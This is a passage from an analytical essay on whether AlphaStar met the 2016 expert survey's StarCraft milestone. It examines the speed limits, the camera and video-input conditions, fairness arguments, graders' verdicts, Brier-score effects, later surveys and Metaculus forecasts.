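This one game is weak evidence of how the camera affected AlphaStar's strength. AlphaStar could have lost it even with an 80% chance of winning. MaNa had also played AlphaStar five times before and had about five weeks to think about its style, although he had never played this particular agent. DeepMind changed the view and the training time together, so one game could not separate their effects.

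### Tighter rules on the ladder

DeepMind tightened the rules for the version that reached Grandmaster, limiting it to 22 non-duplicate actions in any five-second window, less than half the 50 allowed in December. AlphaStar waited 370 milliseconds on average between looks at the game, and sometimes several seconds. About 110 milliseconds more passed between a look and the resulting action. Together, these delays came to about 480 milliseconds, up from the 350 DeepMind calculated the same way in January.

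The paper also compares AlphaStar's APM with that of human ladder players. The "top 0.1%" columns show the APM that each exceeded only 0.1% of the time.

| Race | AlphaStar average | Human average | AlphaStar, top 0.1% | Human, top 0.1% | AlphaStar maximum | Human maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 200 | 260 | 554 | 789 | 755 | 890 |
| Protoss | 205 | 234 | 537 | 907 | 621 | 1,814 |
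| Zerg | 259 | 317 | 823 | 1,663 | 1,192 | 4,199 |

DeepMind's limit of 22 actions in five seconds works out to 264 APM. AlphaStar's peaks could exceed that because the game's APM counts actions differently from the limit, and because AlphaStar could mark a single action to repeat several times. The human figures have the same weakness as in January, since they include spam. Still, AlphaStar's own highest peaks were now much lower. Before the paper came out, Korzekwa looked at replays from accounts that players suspected were AlphaStar and found peaks of no more than 380 APM, which occurred outside combat.

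Vinyals and colleagues also tested other speed limits in their simplified setup. Halving the limit barely changed AlphaStar's rating, from 1,540 to 1,536, but much tighter limits hurt it. Raising the limit hurt it too, possibly because the agent then spent more of its training on fine control and less on varied strategies. These results suggest that AlphaStar did not need every action the rules allowed, but the ratings came from games against other AlphaStar agents, so they don't show how much speed helps against people.

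The ladder version of AlphaStar also had to move a camera. For visible enemy units outside the camera's view, it received each unit's location and owner but not its type, roughly the information a player gets from the dots on the overview map. The camera made the game harder. Agents trained only by imitation beat the built-in Elite AI in 96% of games without the camera and 87% with it.

Some differences from human play remained. AlphaStar could select any set of its own units anywhere on the map and aim at places outside the camera's view more accurately than a person can. It aimed less accurately inside the view because it had to choose points on a coarse grid that covered the whole map.

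TLO advised DeepMind on these rules and judged the result "very fair". He wrote that AlphaStar had excellent control but not on a level "that a human couldn't theoretically achieve", and that it sometimes missed things when he attacked in several places at once. He had played both versions, but he was also on the team and co-authored the paper, so his opinion is not independent. The lower speed limit and the camera are better evidence of fairness than his approval, and they resolve much of the January criticism.

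AlphaStar did not meet the survey item's condition of playing from a video of the screen. The ladder version received a list of up to 512 units and other objects, with each one's type, position, health and other properties where the rules allowed. It also received a map divided into a 128-by-128 grid, showing features such as the height of the ground. People have to infer or remember some of this information, such as the time until a unit can attack again. The camera restricted which facts AlphaStar received, but the game still supplied them as data, so AlphaStar never had to find a unit in an image. DeepMind never showed a version of AlphaStar beating professionals from video.

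### Whether any match can be fair

A defender of AlphaStar might say that this is asking too much, because people can always find another difference to object to. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) gives the most developed version of this argument. It divides fairness into seven parts, each a way in which a person and a program may differ: what they perceive, how they act, how much they have practised, what knowledge others have given them, how much computing power they have, their emotions and their common-sense knowledge of the world.

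Removing one difference between a program and a human player tends to expose another. A program that has to play from pixels can still measure distances on the screen exactly, and unlike human vision, its view has no blind spot or blurred edges. If it also has to use a robotic hand, someone can object that it never gets tired or nervous. People have advantages too, such as guessing from experience that a picture of fire means danger. Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair opponent would have to be essentially a flesh-and-blood human, and that success in one game therefore can't show that a program has human-level intelligence.

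This is a good reason not to draw large conclusions from AlphaStar's wins or expect agreement on the perfect APM limit. But AlphaStar still has to meet the survey item's input clause, under which a program must win when given a video of the screen. The item doesn't require a fair match or human-level intelligence, and an outsider can check what a program was given without settling what fairness means.

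Canaan and colleagues also argue that requiring programs to play from pixels could delay good research on games, since people don't usually admire expert players for recognizing shapes. That may well have justified DeepMind's choice of input. But the task that researchers forecast in 2016 included recognizing shapes, so a program that skips this step has done a somewhat easier task.

The same reading helps AlphaStar on speed. Grace and colleagues limited practice in their Go item, so they could have limited speed in the StarCraft item too. They didn't, so a program that played from video at 1,500 APM could meet it, even if its opponents found the match unfair.

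## How the forecast has been judged

In early 2023, Patrick Levermore (2023) of the research organisation Rethink Priorities marked each of the survey's 32 milestones true or false. He first marked StarCraft true, then changed it to false within days when a reader objected. Another reader thought either verdict was reasonable, because a lab might have been able to do the task even though none had. The disagreement was over who counts as "the best" players and how much evidence is needed to call a task "feasible".

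### Professionals or champions?

The argument for judging the forecast true was that "the best human players" could mean professionals. On that reading, AlphaStar exceeded the required 50% win rate, winning ten of its eleven games against TLO and MaNa.

The wording of the other milestones makes that reading hard to defend. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), a later questionnaire that reused the list, asks when AI will outperform "professional game testers" at Atari games but when it will beat "the best" players at StarCraft and Go. The stronger wording for StarCraft was evidently deliberate. However, "players" is plural, so a program shouldn't have to beat the world champion in particular. Winning at least half its games against roughly the top ten players would seem to be enough. MaNa was probably just outside that group, and TLO playing Protoss was well outside it.

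The writer Scott Alexander objected that AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of players but not the champions, and that there had been no visible progress since 2019. His *Through a Glass Darkly* also lists the milestone as not achieved. Levermore agreed that "best" should probably mean the very best.

Some of his supporting details don't match the record. He credited AlphaStar with a top-20 score, but by the ladder percentiles roughly 60 Europeans ranked above even its Protoss. He also said it won two of three games against Serral, while the commentator who described those games counted four wins in five. By either count AlphaStar won more than half the games, so the results alone don't support a "false" verdict. The conditions of the games, which Levermore described as heavy restrictions on Serral, do support it.

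AlphaStar's input was a simpler reason to judge the milestone unmet. While discussing a different milestone, Levermore said he thought a StarCraft program could train on other data but could use only the video while playing. AlphaStar received lists of units from the game as it played, so it fails that test even if "best" is read as "professional".

Zhang and colleagues also left StarCraft off their list of achieved milestones. By January 2022 they counted only two from the 2016 survey: poker, which the program Pluribus won in 2019, and Atari, which they credited to DeepMind's 2020 program Agent57. Based on the 2016 answers, they had expected about four, with a plausible range of one to seven. Adding StarCraft would have raised the total to three, still below the forecast but within that range.

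In their supplement, Zhang and colleagues explain that AlphaStar beat top players but not the "very best". They wrongly describe it as "using video input", an error in AlphaStar's favor. They also equate the top 0.15% of the European server with roughly 1,000 players, but that ladder had about 90,000 players, and 0.15% of them is about 135. Neither error affects their conclusion, which depends on how strong AlphaStar's opponents were. They did, however, discuss StarCraft among milestones that were close to being met or might already be feasible.

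Graders disagree about Atari as well as StarCraft. Levermore and Alexander both marked the Atari milestone as not achieved, despite Agent57. Show matches can also make the news without settling a forecast made three years earlier. *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* (2020) describes a wider problem with such matches, which are impressive but produce "very limited interpretable results" about the strengths and weaknesses of the methods behind them.

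### What the verdict does to the experts' score

Levermore wanted to know how accurate the experts had been overall, so he calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes:

B = (1/N) Σ (p_i − o_i)²

Here p_i is the probability given to milestone i, o_i is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, and N is 32. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

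He used the medians from the fixed-probabilities framing and worked out the probabilities they implied for 5.5 years after the survey. About 6.5 years had passed, but he allowed a year for a lab to carry out and disclose a newly feasible task. He rounded each forecast down to the last probability it had reached, or up to 10% if it had reached none, rather than fitting curves to the medians.

The median forecasts for StarCraft were 2, 5 and 10 years, so at 5.5 years it counted as a 50% forecast. Its squared error is therefore 0.25 whether the milestone happened, which gives (0.5 − 1)², or didn't, which gives (0.5 − 0)².

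The experts' score worsened from 0.19 to 0.21 when Levermore revised StarCraft and one other milestone. All of the change came from the other milestone, which required AI to explain its moves in a computer game to a layperson. Levermore had marked it false, but changed his mind after ChatGPT explained its Scrabble moves well. The experts' medians for it were 5, 10 and 15 years, which round down to a 10% forecast, so changing the outcome to true raised its squared error from 0.01 to 0.81. This raised the total over all 32 milestones from 6.00 to 6.80. Dividing those totals by 32 gives 0.1875 and 0.2125, which round to the two published scores.

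The StarCraft verdict does matter for another of Levermore's results. He tested whether the experts would have done better by giving dates 1.5 times later or 1.5 times sooner, and found that both changes made them worse. If every date is 1.5 times later, StarCraft reaches an even chance at 7.5 years, so at 5.5 years it counts as a 10% forecast. It then adds 0.01 if the milestone is false and 0.81 if it is true. Applying his rules to the medians he published gives these scores:

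| Experts' dates | Score if StarCraft is false | Score if StarCraft is true |
|---|---|---|
| As given | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 1.5 times later | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Levermore gives higher figures for the shifted dates, with 0.26 in his summary and 0.27 in the main text for the later dates, and 0.29 for the sooner ones. Calculations from the published medians don't match these figures, but the experts' actual dates score best with either set of figures. Counting the StarCraft milestone as met would have strengthened the case against later dates by nearly doubling the penalty for moving them, from 0.03 to 0.055.

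Rounding is also part of the reason StarCraft scores the same whether the milestone is judged true or false. A gamma curve through its three medians gives about 56% at 5.5 years, which would add 0.19 if the milestone were true and 0.32 if it were false. The survey's combined forecast reached 50% only at six years, so Levermore's rules would round it down to 10%. A "true" verdict would then add 0.81 to the experts' score, while a "false" one would add 0.01. The same verdict can therefore help the experts, hurt them or leave their score unchanged, depending on which version of their forecast is scored and how.

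A simpler check is to count the milestones that happened. Under his rules, seven milestones had a 50% forecast, and three of them happened, or four if StarCraft is included. Both counts are about as close to half as seven milestones allow, so the experts look well calibrated at that level whichever verdict on StarCraft is right.

The StarCraft verdict matters more for Levermore's impression that AI had advanced more slowly in game playing than the experts predicted. Three of those seven milestones were about computer games: StarCraft, Angry Birds, and beating novices at half of Atari games after twenty minutes of practice. He marked all three false. If he had marked StarCraft true, one of the three would have been met, and the results would be little evidence of a lag.

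### Could a lab have done it anyway?

These verdicts all depend on what someone had publicly shown, but the survey asked only whether a leading lab could do the task within a year. Levermore acknowledged that his public test was stricter than the survey's standard.

A commenter on his post argued that StarCraft might pass the looser test. The commenter accepted that AlphaStar had not beaten the best players more than half the time and had not played from the screen. But DeepMind had limited its speed, and the survey item doesn't clearly require such a limit. The commenter saw no reason a version without the limits couldn't beat the best humans, or a lab couldn't train an image classifier to turn the screen into the data AlphaStar needed.

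The first step of this argument is plausible, since speed probably helped AlphaStar against MaNa, and a program with no speed limit could control even more units at once. But raising the limit didn't help in DeepMind's own tests, and more speed would have done little to prevent strategic mistakes like the one that lost the live game in January 2019. A champion with time to practise would look for more of these mistakes.

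A lab could produce labelled images in bulk to train a program to read the screen, because the game can supply the correct list of units for any moment. On Levermore's reading of the video clause, this would be allowed as long as the finished program saw only the screen. Reading the screen reliably during a match is harder. If a classifier identifies each unit correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get a screen of 100 units entirely right only 37% of the time (0.99^100). Many errors would be harmless, and comparing successive frames would remove some of them. But units also overlap in large battles, and the program would have to work out details from the video that AlphaStar received as data.

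The experts' forecast for Angry Birds makes it harder to dismiss the difficulty of playing StarCraft from video. Angry Birds is a much simpler game, in which players knock down towers of blocks with a catapult, and the experts were 90% sure that AI would have mastered it by 2023. According to Zhang and colleagues, the organizers of the game's AI competition suspected that deep learning was poorly suited to it because programs received only video. This doesn't show that StarCraft from video was out of reach, especially since most of the winning teams came from academic labs with far less computing power than DeepMind.

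The time limit is less of a problem. DeepMind took less than a year to get from the January 2019 version of AlphaStar to the Grandmaster version. A lab starting in mid-2022 would have had that work to build on, along with almost three more years of research. Such a lab could probably have made a program that played from video, with no limit on its speed, and won half its games against unprepared champions. But nobody tested video input and unlimited speed together, and even software that reads the screen well enough on its own might make the program lose close fights that its speed would otherwise win.

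Alexander had also allowed for this possibility in his objection, but called it speculative. A grader who gives StarCraft credit for what a lab could have done should consider giving other untried milestones some credit too. When asked about such milestones, Levermore guessed that if top labs had spent the previous year trying, there was a 40–50% chance they would have achieved two of four others he had marked false: Angry Birds, the quick Atari test, folding laundry, and Go with limited practice. He put little weight on the guess.

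### The later expert surveys

AI Impacts asked AI researchers the same StarCraft question in 2022, with the same definition of "feasible", and their answers could in principle have settled whether AlphaStar reached the milestone. Alexander gives 2025 as the median date for an even chance that the task would be feasible. Taken at face value, this means the typical respondent thought that no lab could yet do the task within a year.

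The same respondents gave a median date of 2027 for AI winning the World Series of Poker, although Alexander's judges all agreed that Pluribus had met that milestone in 2019. Alexander found that they expected to wait between four and ten years for five milestones that ChatGPT met about three months after the survey. The respondents missed results already published in their own field, so their answers can't tell us much about whether AlphaStar fell short. Many may not have known the details of AlphaStar's matches, or may have assumed that any question still on the list was still open.

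Alexander suspected that respondents were choosing numbers of years that sounded reasonable for an easy or a hard problem, whatever the current date. The StarCraft answers partly fit this idea. The median wait was five years in 2016 and three in 2022, so in six years the expected date moved back by four, from 2021 to 2025. (Alexander's table has the 2016 date as 2020 and the shift as five years, but the published median of five years points to 2021.)

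The next survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), questioned 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Each milestone received around 250 estimates, ten times as many as StarCraft had in 2016. Across the 32 repeated tasks, the expected date was on average a year earlier than in 2022. For StarCraft, the typical answer in the fixed-probabilities framing was about half a year later than before, a change that was not statistically significant (p = 0.52).

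Grace and colleagues kept every task from 2016 whether or not they thought AI had already achieved it, so their asking about StarCraft again doesn't show whether they thought AlphaStar had achieved that task.

### Two questions on Metaculus

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that scores users' predictions for accuracy, answered two narrower questions about StarCraft. These had the advantage of being about what an AI system would do, rather than what a lab could do if it tried.

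*When will an AI system score an impressive defeat*, a Metaculus question about beating a professional StarCraft II player, drew 258 forecasters. Their median date was 8 August 2019, and the middle half of their forecast ran from 29 January 2019 to 29 July 2020. The question resolved on 24 January 2019, the day DeepMind revealed AlphaStar's wins over TLO and MaNa. That was more than six months before the median and five days before the middle half began.

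In November 2019, a user called SynthBioWpnsKill1GHum2050 (2019) set a harder test in *When will an AI defeat one of the top-10 StarCraft 2 players?*, and 154 people made forecasts. The question closed on 30 November 2023 and resolved as "More than 30 Nov 2023", meaning that no such defeat had been recorded by then.

The question behind the second result opened about two weeks after AlphaStar reportedly beat Serral at BlizzCon, so the result is better evidence about the next four years than about those games. It also can't show that beating a top-ten player was technically hard, because DeepMind had declared its StarCraft project complete just before the question opened. Forecasters had to predict whether anyone would still want to try, which respondents to the 2016 survey were told to ignore.

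The results of the two questions depended heavily on the choice of opponent. AlphaStar defeated a professional well ahead of the forecast, but the standard in the question about the top ten was not met within four years. The survey item is closer to the top-ten question and also requires the AI to play from video.

### The 90% date

Experts asked in the fixed-probabilities framing gave a 90% chance of success within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. AlphaStar's public record did not meet the item as written by then, because it was not playing from video in any of its wins, so only another system's results could confirm the forecast.

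Because the definition of "feasible" allows a year, a successful demonstration as late as mid-2027 could still show that the task had been feasible in mid-2026. If someone repeats Levermore's exercise with the same allowance, StarCraft will no longer add the same amount to the experts' total whether the milestone is true or false. Their 90% forecast would add 0.01 if it is true and 0.81 if it is false.
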